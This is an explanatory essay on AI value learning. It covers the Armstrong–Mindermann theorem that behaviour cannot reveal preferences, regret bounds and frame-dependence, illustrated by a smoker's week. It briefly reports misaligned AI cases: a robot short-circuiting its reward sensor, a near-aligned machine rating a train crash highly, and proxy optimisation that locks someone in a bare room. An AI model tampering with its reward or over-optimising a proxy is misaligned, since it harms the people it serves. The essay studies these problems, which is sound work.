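To exclude these functions, we would have to look inside the agent, as Chalmers did with automata. We might require it to have separate parts that represent outcomes, compare them and control its actions, so that changing its values would systematically change its behaviour. A rock has no such parts, and although the smoker may have them, they are unlikely to contain a list of points for smoking on particular days.

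A microphysical description would help with this test, because it covers what happens inside the smoker's head as well as what she does. We would still have to decide which processes in her brain count as wanting something and which count as getting in the way. Chalmers accepts that a brain probably implements many automata at once, and that our choice of which ones to use in describing it may depend on our purposes. This is harmless when a computer runs two programs. But we could describe the smoker's craving as what she wants and her resolution to stop as interference, or the other way round, and both descriptions could fit all the microphysical facts.

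## Does the simplest explanation of behaviour reveal what a person wants?

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same facts, a rule of thumb called Occam's razor, but this isn't enough to tell us what the smoker wants. The ordinary explanation is that she wants to stop and keeps giving in. A trivial utility function, with a separate point for each evening, seems clumsy by comparison. But in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found that when we apply the razor strictly, both the clumsy explanation and one on which she wants nothing at all are about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

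### Planners and rewards

What people do depends on what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants as a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1. They represent how the person pursues it as a planner p, which maps reward functions to policies and includes all of the person's rationality, error and bias. If the reward is for cigarettes, a perfectly rational planner produces the policy that obtains the most cigarettes, while a forgetful planner produces one in which the person sometimes leaves the packet at home.

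A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, and such a pair is called a decomposition of π. For a machine, learning a person's values by watching them means finding the right decomposition.

To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy. The observer can then predict the person perfectly, and further observation would add nothing. Even so, their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

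Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour π. One such planner, p, ignores the reward it receives and always produces π. What the smoker did that week is therefore compatible with her wanting to quit, to smoke forty a day or to become an astronaut.

Much less is possible when we know the planner. Suppose the smoker is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for planners of this kind. If we also know how states follow one another and how much she discounts the future, her behaviour determines her reward function r up to changes of the form

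r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns any number we like to each state. These changes make no difference to her choices. An action that leads to s′ costs an extra γΦ(s′) now and earns an extra Φ(s′) one step later, which is worth γΦ(s′) today. Some ambiguity remains, but we could at least tell a wish to smoke from a wish to stop.

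### What a wrong guess can cost

A cautious machine might not need to know the reward function if it could find a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. To measure how well a policy does, we can use its regret: the highest total reward that any policy could earn, minus the total this one earns. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy π the machine might follow,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

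where the left-hand maximum is over all reward functions R, and the right-hand one is over all reward functions and all policies π′. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

They took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive faulty reward signals, such as a household robot that finds it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The proof considers a machine that acts for t steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and pairs each reward function R with its reverse, 1 − R. If we know nothing about how the reward relates to what the machine observes, its observations fit R and 1 − R equally well.

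Suppose a policy earns a total of G under R. It then earns t − G under the reverse. If M and m are the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under R, the highest possible total under the reverse is t − m. The policy's two regrets are therefore

M − G under R, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under its reverse.

They add up to M − m, so one is at least half of that. M − m is the largest regret possible under R, so we get the bound by choosing the R that maximises it.

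Suppose a machine locks away the smoker's cigarettes on k evenings out of five. If each evening she gets what she wants is worth one point, the machine's regret is 5 − k if she wants to abstain and k if she wants to smoke. One of these is always at least 3. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a smaller example with two states, each favoured by a different candidate reward function. The best a machine can do is alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under either reward function.

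The bound covers every reward function, including ones nobody would take seriously, so it doesn't show how badly a sensible machine would do. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018, also pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound. The reviewer thought that adapting it from an unknown fault to an unknown planner took little work.

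A nearly correct reward function can be harmful too. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) assume that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences, and ask how closely a machine's values must match ours. In their simplest model, training guarantees only that the machine's values and ours disagree about at most a certain share of possible states of the world. They prove that if humans rate some states above others but none as perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough to allow a catastrophe.

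Their example is a railway junction with two trains. On a scale from 0 to 1, humans give 0.9 to letting both trains run straight on, 0.7 to turning one, 0.4 to turning the other, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. A machine might agree about the first three but give the crash a 1. The better it gets at pursuing its values, the more likely a crash becomes. Cross and colleagues prove that such a machine could pass the test, but not how often training would produce one.

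### Five readings of one week

Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward function, which fit any policy but which nobody would accept as an account of a person. The first uses the trivial utility function as its reward function, giving 1 for whatever the person does, and a greedy planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The second gives −1 instead of 1, and its anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. In the third, every reward is zero, and an indifferent planner produces the person's policy whatever the reward.

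We can compare these with the ordinary reading of the smoker's week, in which abstaining has a reward of 1 every evening. Her planner is weak-willed, so she smokes on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday whatever the reward, because her cravings are strong. On Wednesday, when they are mild, she chooses the option with the higher reward. The last row of the table reverses this reading.

| Reading | Planner | Reward for smoking / abstaining on Mon, Tue, Thu, Fri | Reward for smoking / abstaining on Wed | Regret over the week |
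|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants exactly this week | Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 |
| She hates everything she does | Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | 5 |
| She wants nothing | Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| She wants to stop but is weak-willed | Weak-willed | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 4 |
| She wants to smoke but slipped on Wednesday | Weak-willed, reversed | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | 1 |

To reverse a planner, we define −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so that −p treats good as bad and bad as good. If we also reverse the reward function, the two changes cancel:

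−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

All five readings predict the same behaviour during the week. A machine trying to help her would leave her alone under the first reading, stop her from doing whatever she was about to do under the second, hide her cigarettes under the fourth, and make sure she never ran out of them under the fifth.

### Measuring simplicity

The usual formal version of Occam's razor uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A program for "smoke every evening for ten years" is very short. If someone tossed a coin each evening to decide whether to smoke, the shortest program would almost certainly have to list nearly all 3,650 results. We can treat shorter explanations as more probable, for instance by halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program.

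Let K stand for complexity. Anyone who has a program for a compatible pair can get the policy by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. If that instruction takes a bits, then

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

Anyone who has a program for the policy can also turn it into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, they add "ignore the reward and do this" and a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, they add "give 1 if the action matches this policy and 0 otherwise" and "take the action with the highest reward". If these additions take b bits, then

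K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so none is more than a + b bits simpler than a degenerate pair. Every explanation that predicts the smoker's behaviour exactly must contain a full record of it in some form, and that record is what made the trivial utility function look clumsy.

The argument works only if the additions are short, which depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if turning any pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own reverse, adds at most c bits. In most languages, code that picks the action with the highest reward needs little more than a loop and a comparison, so c should be small compared with the length of a program that describes a whole person.

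Under the same condition, a pair and its reverse are about equally simple. Reversing a pair adds at most c bits, and reversing it again restores the original, so their lengths differ by at most c bits. Whatever the correct account of the smoker is, there is another of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite.

Explanations of "about the same length" could still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves the probability, an explanation that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable. The NIPS reviewer complained that the constant in an earlier draft might be large and asked for an upper limit. In the later version, Armstrong and Mindermann ask only that the constant, c, be "intuitively low enough". However, a large gap would help only if the right pair were the shorter one, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. It isn't obvious whether "wants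 to stop but has cravings" or "wants to smoke but slipped on Wednesday" is the shorter program.

### Changing the measure

We could defeat the argument by inventing a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair takes a billion characters to write. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this possibility. Switching between two languages changes the complexity of any pair by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. To design this language, however, we would already have to know what the person wants.

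Another suggestion is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The trivial reward function looks slow, because the greedy planner must check every available action and each check runs the person's whole policy. With a thousand options, the policy runs a thousand times. The indifferent planner avoids this penalty because it runs the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to speed up the greedy planner if it can read the reward function's program. When the program has the form "1 if the action matches this policy", the planner extracts the policy and runs it directly.

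Others have proposed requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. But we could still meet this rule by treating the smoker as indifferent from Monday to Wednesday and as a greedy maximiser of her trivial reward on Thursday and Friday, since a split like this can divide the complexity in whatever proportion is required. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this may not be the simplest pair that meets the rule, but they see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler.

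Shah, who reposted Armstrong's original argument in a series on value learning, cautions that the proof doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, the methods machine learning engineers use to favour simple models. He takes the proof only as a sign that these methods would probably fail too.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the razor would favour the degenerate pairs over a sensible one, meaning one that matches human judgements about rationality. They don't define "sensible" formally, because a definition would probably already solve the problem of finding a sensible pair. They give three reasons for the conjecture.

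The first is how detailed human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and each person. Any pair determines how much regret a person has in every situation. This regret is the same at every step for the degenerate pairs, but describing it for a sensible pair would take a vast and irregular list of values.

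Their second reason is that people's judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about whether the Allais choices are rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any sensible pair would therefore contain information that isn't in the smoker's policy, about whoever judged the pair sensible. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue similarly that the pair contains more information than the policy, because someone who knows the policy can still be unsure about the pair. This doesn't tell us how much more, and a few extra bits would not support the conjecture.

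The third reason is that people have been trying for thousands of years to find a simple way to infer values from behaviour, without success. This is weak evidence, since the laws of physics also took a very long time to find and some of them are simple.

These reasons don't rule out that the sensible pair is also the simplest. Any program that describes a person must be long, because people behave in complicated ways. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces the smoker's behaviour works by weighing a wish to stop against a craving, so that specifying the sensible pair adds little to its length. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write them would include the sensible pair. The conjecture would be false, but the reverse of the sensible pair would still be within c bits of the sensible pair.

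The draft that the reviewers read derived the result from a formal assumption that the facts about a person's biases add a great deal of complexity even when we know the policy. The reviewer who asked about the constant called this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on humans.

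Silly theories can fit all the data in physics too, but this doesn't undermine physics in the same way. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor counts against the angels, but a physicist who believed in them would still get every prediction right. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions, yet lead to very different results if a machine acts on them. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning, who may want the coffee or may wish they could wake up without it. A machine might even decide that people want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it, because anyone who did try it would then seem to want more.

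### An agent with three buttons

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post on the same result, Armstrong describes a simple agent called H. There are three buttons, B₀, B₁ and X. H starts by pressing B₀ every turn, and switches between B₀ and B₁ whenever somebody else presses X. After a fixed number of turns, it shuts off. This is a complete description of H's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

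Suppose H runs for ten turns and somebody presses X once, after the fourth. H presses B₀ four times and B₁ six times. Armstrong considers three reward functions:

- A point for every press of B₀. H scores 4 out of 10, and we could describe X as coercive brain surgery that stopped it getting what it wanted.
- A point for every press of B₁. H scores 6, and X released it from some tiresome social obligation.
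- A point for pressing B₀ when the number of presses of X so far is even, and B₁ when it is odd. H scores 10, and X changed which button it enjoys.

Nothing about H favours one of these stories over the others. Armstrong thinks the example matters for humans because other people and events can change our behaviour too, and we need to know whether they injured us, freed us or changed our tastes.

Some readers replied that H has no preferences. One compared it to a retractable pen, which also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and suggested talking of rewards only for agents that predict the results of their actions and choose between them, such as a chess computer. Armstrong asked exactly what the requirement would be, since many human values also shift for reasons that may not be relevant. He later said his own solution would use the reader's idea. But a chess computer that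 protects its bishops raises the same question as H. It might be trying to keep them, or it might be trying to win but overvalue them because its program is badly written.

### Evidence from outside the policy

Another reader thought that if pressing X lowers H's evolutionary fitness, then X damaged H and the first story is right. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related idea, that many human biases are an efficient use of a limited brain in the environment where our ancestors lived, which might tell us something about our planners. They think this would be extremely hard to work out, and that it assumes we roughly aim to maximise our evolutionary fitness, which they say is "certainly not the case". For instance, people who use contraception lower their evolutionary fitness without failing at their own goals.

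Looking inside the brain is more promising, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where it would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has them. Her call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

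If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half. However, this helps only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. The theorems concern only what we can infer from a policy, so they don't show that brain data is useless, but we would still need assumptions to interpret that data.

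We could also experiment on the person. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the successes and failures, but may misperceive them. An observer sees only the choices. Suppose option A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and option B 40 per cent, and the person mistakes half of all failures for successes. To them, A seems to succeed 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of the time and B seems to succeed 40 + 30 = 70 per cent. Now suppose a second person perceives outcomes correctly, and their options really do succeed 80 and 70 per cent of the time. If both people start with the same beliefs and use the same rule for choosing, they are equally likely to make any given series of choices, so the observer cannot tell from the choices which person they are watching.

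An observer who can interfere has more success detecting confirmation bias, in which people discount failures more heavily the surer they are of an option. The observer makes the person's favourite option fail many times in a row, and a biased person sticks with it when an unbiased one would abandon it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run separates the two types as reliably as we like, provided the person is confident enough at the start. The test doesn't work for every bias, since someone who sees all their failures correctly but overlooks some successes would react just as an unbiased person would.

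These results fit Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the test relies on a particular model of how people learn and choose, and on knowing what counts as a failure for them. Without those assumptions, the test could not rule out that a person who keeps choosing the failing option simply likes it.

### Why people agree about one another's wants

In practice, we often agree about what other people want. The smoker's friends would probably all say that she wants to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake, and observing behaviour can't settle either question. They compare this to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what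 is.

Many normative assumptions are so familiar that we hardly notice them. Gorman and Armstrong's examples include the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Others are about how to resolve conflicts within a person, for example by giving moral values more weight than matters of taste. The smoker's friends may be assuming that what she says she wants counts for more than what she does when she has a craving.

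These assumptions might still come from experience. Children hear adults explain what people want and point out when someone has made a mistake, and could learn to make the same judgements. Gorman and Armstrong think machines could similarly learn values from behaviour if some of the examples came with labels. But the learner must first accept that the labels are right, which Gorman and Armstrong also count as a normative assumption.

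People still disagree about how many assumptions we need. One of Armstrong's critics argued that a few obvious ones would be enough. That morning the critic had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. A reversed reward function implies that they wanted to stab themselves, so the critic thought we could reject it and many others. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but thought that many wrong ones simpler than the right one would remain. He argued that rejecting them all by adding examples would amount to writing the right one by hand. The critic expected a machine to generalise from a reasonable number of examples, but Armstrong wanted to see the assumptions written out before he believed they were enough.

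Another reader suggested requiring that the planner be much better than chance at getting its reward. Shah replied that our actions might, for reasons we don't understand, be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine that assumed we were good at getting what we want would infer that we wanted that future.

Later researchers have mostly accepted that some assumptions are necessary. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the result to explain why every method that infers rewards from behaviour alone relies on a strong assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward, together with enough data, would suffice.

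In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong separates two reasons for saying that somebody wants something. One is to predict what they will do, and the other is to find out what would satisfy them. A shopkeeper who only needs to predict how many cigarettes the smoker will buy next week can use any of the five readings in the table, but a friend who wants to help the smoker has to choose one.

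## What must be chosen before values can be read off a person?

A friend who wants to help the smoker has to choose one reading of her week. Before that, the friend has already made other choices, such as assuming that the smoker is one person from Monday to Friday, that she could have left the packet alone, and that her craving gets in the way of what she wants. A descriptive frame is the full set of choices an observer makes before attributing any preferences.

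Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that people are physical systems, so inferring their preferences requires first choosing a model of them and their environment. Steiner lists five things to settle: the state of the environment, which physical system to interpret, how to draw inferences from it, how to resolve its inconsistencies, and how to extend the results to new situations. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can only say whether a system has agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, after deciding what its boundary is, what the source of its actions is, what counts as having a goal and what counts as adapting.

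### Where the person ends

Abel and colleagues think that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries between itself and the world. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which we can treat a stick in someone's hand as part of the person or as an object in the world, depending on what the person is doing with it.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change whether someone has made a mistake. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) discusses programs that learn to play video games and often shrink the screen image before using it. We can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. Either way, the program plays the same and earns the same score, but the best possible policy can differ.

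Suppose a colour-blind shopper has to choose between a ripe red tomato worth 1 and an unripe green one worth 0, and can't tell them apart. The shopper gets 0.5 on average. If we count the shopper's eyes as part of the surroundings, the shopper receives two identical images and could not have done better. If we count the eyes as part of the shopper, the shopper receives different light from each tomato, so the best possible average is 1 and the shopper falls 0.5 short. Similarly, we can count the smoker's craving either as one of her wants, which a cigarette satisfies, or as an obstacle she has to cope with, like bad weather.

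Biology might provide a less arbitrary boundary. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) proposes that an organism is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going, and goal-directed if its activity favours its own survival. This puts the smoker's lungs inside the boundary and the cigarette packet outside, and it suggests that smoking is a mistake. But by the same standard, anything else people knowingly risk their health for, such as climbing mountains, would also be a mistake. The theory seems better suited to describing bacteria than to working out what a particular person wants.

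We also have to decide whether to treat a person as one agent over time or as a series of agents. If a woman smokes for ten years and then quits, we can describe her as one agent who planned to enjoy cigarettes only while she was young, or as an earlier agent who liked them and a later one who didn't.

The environment must also be chosen. One of Steiner's readers thought it harmless that people want apples in one environment and Doritos in another, as long as they have coherent preferences within each environment and about which environment to live in. The reader admitted that the second condition can fail, because the environment people prefer can depend on the one they are in. For example, a modern person might want to live in a high-tech future that would terrify their ancestors. Steiner replied that people aren't coherent even within a single environment.

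### Options and outcomes

Some sequence of hand movements would produce a cure for cancer, and nobody performs it. Steiner uses this kind of example to point out that we don't conclude that people prefer cancer. We count an action as an option only if the person could have thought of it and carried it out, and we have to choose how strictly to apply that test. If a smoker has never heard of a nearby stop-smoking clinic, we can't infer from her not going there whether she wants to stop.

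A person must also be the source of their actions. Abel and colleagues explain that when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, it is more natural to trace the fall to the ball and its operator than to call falling an action of the wall. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues cite work by Kenton and colleagues on finding agents in causal models, which are diagrams of what affects what. Whether such a model contains an agent depends on which variables we include. If a model of the smoker contains only the nicotine in her blood and the lighting of cigarettes, the nicotine causes her to light up much as the ball causes the wall to fall. If we add what she expects a cigarette to do for her, and find that changing this expectation changes whether she lights up, she looks more like someone making a decision.

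People also switch between descriptions of outcomes without noticing. Steiner observes that "I like dancing" refers to one of the larger parts of a day, while "I like tasting sugar" refers to a sensation that lasts a few seconds. The smoker has the same difficulty in comparing a few minutes of calm after a cigarette with years of being a non-smoker.

### Goals, mistakes and adaptation

Abel and colleagues make the familiar argument that we can find a goal for anything, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. To dismiss such goals, we need a further principle, such as counting a goal only when it helps explain what the system does. The goal we choose then determines what counts as a mistake.

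Their argument about adaptation starts from the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A policy that always gives the same action in the same situation adapts in one sense, because its actions change with the situation, but not in another, because the rule itself never changes. The smoker lights up when her craving is strong and abstains when it is mild. If adapting means learning from experience, five evenings of this are not enough to show that she is an agent.

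Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that we have to choose and that different choices can give different verdicts, not that every choice is equally good. They also leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) treats this dependence as a defect. It objects that predicting a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't reveal the mechanism that causes its actions, and that the verdict may vary with the observer. Knowing the mechanism would help, but as with a microphysical description, it wouldn't settle which parts count as wanting something.

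### Conflicts and new situations

Steiner wants bacon and wants to stay slim, and both desires help predict what Steiner will eat. An observer who has found both must still decide how they combine. Some ways of combining desires are clearly wrong even though they respect each desire separately. Steiner thinks it would be a mistake for someone who likes dancing and sugar to give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar all day. Steiner also imagines a machine that settles every evenly balanced moral question by choosing the answer that leads to more paperclips. On each question, the machine picks an answer that people find as good as the other, but something is wrong with how it decides.

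Extending preferences to new situations requires another choice. Suppose a smoker wants to quit, and someone invents a harmless cigarette. She has no reason to refuse it if she wants to quit because she fears lung disease, but she has a reason if she wants to be free of the habit. Until the harmless cigarette exists, either motive could lead her to say and do the same things.

### Three frames for the smoker

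Here are three frames we could use for the smoker's five evenings.

In the weekly frame, she is a single agent who chooses how many evenings to smoke and makes no mistakes. Suppose each evening's smoking gives her 1 unit of pleasure, and smoking on n evenings does n²/8 units of harm to her health. Her utility for the week is then n − n²/8, which is 2 for four evenings and 1.875 for three or five, so smoking on four evenings is exactly what she wants.

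The evening frame treats her as a separate agent each evening, who decides only about that evening and also makes no mistakes. Four of these agents want to smoke and Wednesday's doesn't. None of them has a view about the week as a whole, so we can't say what "she" wants until we decide how to combine their preferences. If we use a majority vote, she would smoke every evening. If we let each agent decide for itself, she would smoke every evening except Wednesday, which is what she actually did.

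The craving frame is the ordinary explanation of her week, that she is weak-willed. On this view, she plans to abstain every evening, and the four evenings when a craving overrides her plan are mistakes.

| Frame | Mistakes | What she wants | What a helper should do | If she can't smoke on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | None | To smoke on four evenings out of five | Leave her alone | She smokes on Wednesday to make up for it |
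| Evening | None | Something different on different evenings | Ask her each evening | She abstains on Wednesday as before |
| Craving | Smoking on four evenings | Not to smoke at all | Hide her cigarettes | She abstains on Wednesday as before |

All three frames fit the five evenings perfectly, and all three can also fit her saying that she wants to stop. In the craving frame, she is reporting what she wants. In the evening frame, she is speaking for whichever agent is in charge at the time. In the weekly frame, she may only mean that she wishes cigarettes were less harmful.

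A small change within a frame can matter as much as a change of frame. Suppose that in the evening frame, each agent gets 1 point for having its own way that evening and half a point for every other evening without a cigarette. In the smoker's actual week, Monday's agent gets 1 point for smoking and 0.5 for Wednesday, a total of 1.5. If nobody smoked all week, it would get 2, and Wednesday's agent would get 3 instead of 1. All five agents would therefore prefer a week without cigarettes, yet each of the four who smoke does better by smoking, whatever the others do. Under this scoring, the smoker wants to stop in the sense that all her evening agents prefer it, but none of them has made a mistake.

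Experiments can help us choose between such descriptions. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a single agent if treating it as one correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the error by 88.6 per cent when each country used the median vote, but increased it by 9.3 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone. Whether it is useful to treat a country as a single agent can therefore depend on its voting rule.

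The same approach would test whether the smoker's evenings belong to one weekly agent. We could make smoking impossible on Monday and see whether she smokes on Wednesday instead. If she does, that supports the weekly frame with the utilities above. If she doesn't, we still can't tell the evening frame from the craving frame. We might offer her a pill that removes cravings, but if she refused it, we would have to decide whether the refusal was her own choice or another effect of the craving.

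### Are there true values to find?

Steiner concludes that people have no "True Values", no single correct set for a machine to discover. If different accounts of what someone wants all fit the exact state of their brain, Steiner thinks several of them can be acceptable models of that person, and we shouldn't treat them as rival guesses about a hidden fact. Steiner compares this to writing pi as a fraction. 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, but neither is the one true fraction for pi. Pi itself corresponds to the whole physical person, not to a list of their values.

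Some models are still better than others, and Steiner would choose between them by how people want to be modelled. The smoker might say that her cravings shouldn't count as what she really wants, and a machine should take this into account. This is circular, because the machine needs some model of her to work out what she is asking for. Steiner finds the circularity acceptable, but concedes elsewhere that the result of such a process can depend on its starting point. Even the decision to learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution has to be made beforehand.

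A commenter argued that Steiner had shown only that good answers are hard to find. The commenter said "no True Values" could mean that no set of desires predicts a person perfectly, which is obviously true but not very interesting, or that no set comes close, which a list of difficult choices doesn't prove. Steiner replied that the argument was aimed at the habit of assuming that a person has a utility function and judging a machine against it, and asked how we could talk about misaligned machines without such a standard.

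The commenter is right that having to choose doesn't rule out a best choice. But the smoker's three frames fit the same evenings equally well, so if a good answer is just one that predicts well, there are at least three. Calling one of them the best requires another standard, which the commenter didn't propose. The commenter also seems right that warnings about machines with slightly wrong values don't depend on this dispute. According to those warnings, a near miss could be disastrous even if true values exist, and the problem is no easier if they don't.

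Steiner also argued that people can't simply point to values stored in their heads, and have to identify them by how they affect behaviour. Another critic replied by imagining a robot whose builder has programmed a utility function into it. We can describe the robot as atoms, circuits or code, and might attribute different goals to it each time. Yet when the builder talks about "the utility function I programmed", it is clear what the builder means. The critic thought "human values" could be equally definite, because the speaker has a particular level of description in mind. This doesn't settle what the smoker wants. Her friends may well have a level of description in mind when they say "what she wants", but we have already seen three frames at that level.

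### The utility function of a machine that serves her

One proposal is to imagine a machine that is perfectly aligned with the smoker and say that its utility function is hers. A machine that makes coherent decisions has a utility function, so we would not have to look for one in the smoker herself.

The commenter who proposed this didn't believe it, for two reasons. First, human values are complicated and the possible arrangements of matter are almost endless, so there will always be situations where even an aligned machine has no good estimate of what people would want. A machine with a definite utility for every possible situation would have preferences too simple to be ours. Second, the commenter thought that what people want depends on their surroundings and keeps changing with them, so an aligned machine would have to keep learning from people and would never have a finished utility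 function that we could assign to them.

The proposal also puts the steps in the wrong order. A machine that hides the smoker's cigarettes and a machine that buys them for her could both be perfectly coherent. We would need to know what she wants before we could tell which machine is aligned with her.

### Values that a number leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that utilities and rewards are the right form for human values. A reward that depends only on the present state and action can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, because handing over £10 is worth more if you promised last week to do so. We can add the promise to the description of the state, but we must know in advance that promises matter. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem, but it is so flexible that it again allows trivial utility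 functions. It can also be impractical to evaluate. For example, someone could prefer road networks that allow a short enough route through every city, but checking whether a large network has such a route can take too long.

A utility function also requires completeness, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences are complete. They give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If this person considered the two equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the matter, but it might well not. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, experiments have found such gaps in people's preferences, so a utility function is at best an approximation.

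Their deeper objection is that we construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as health, beauty and honesty, and a ranking leaves those reasons out. They also note that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it or a considered judgement that it is better. These can conflict. The smoker, for example, is disposed to smoke, but she may not enjoy it much and judges that she should stop.

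Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the standards against one another as far as they can, and then decides what to do. On Monday the smoker might evaluate a cigarette as good for calm and company and bad for health. The model records these reasons, which would help to predict how she would respond to the harmless cigarette. But she may have smoked because she gave calm more weight than health, or because she gave health more weight and then failed to act on it, and the weekly and craving frames differ on which explanation is correct.

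To interpret errors, they would assume that people make reasonably good use of limited time and thinking power. This helps rule out the interpretation that the smoker hates everything she does, since reliably choosing the worst option takes as much thought as choosing the best. They think this assumption may succeed where a preference for simplicity fails, but it is still normative.

### If most frames agree

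The choice of frame usually makes little difference. Under all three, the smoker wants lunch and doesn't want her flat to burn down. In a story Steiner retells, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought out of their pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Any reasonable model of the trainers implies they wanted a clean pool, so we can say the scheme went wrong without settling anything about true values.

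Agreement between models of what people want in ordinary situations is less reassuring when a powerful system is optimising for one of them. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that we often replace a complex value with a simple measure, such as health with a step count, and discusses when maximising the measure does harm. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Steiner restates it without referring to true values, saying that making the world extremely good according to one model of what people want is often bad according to the others. For example, a machine that maximised the smoker's evenings without a cigarette could lock her in a bare room, which would count as success in the craving frame as we defined it but would be a disaster on almost any fuller account of what she wants.

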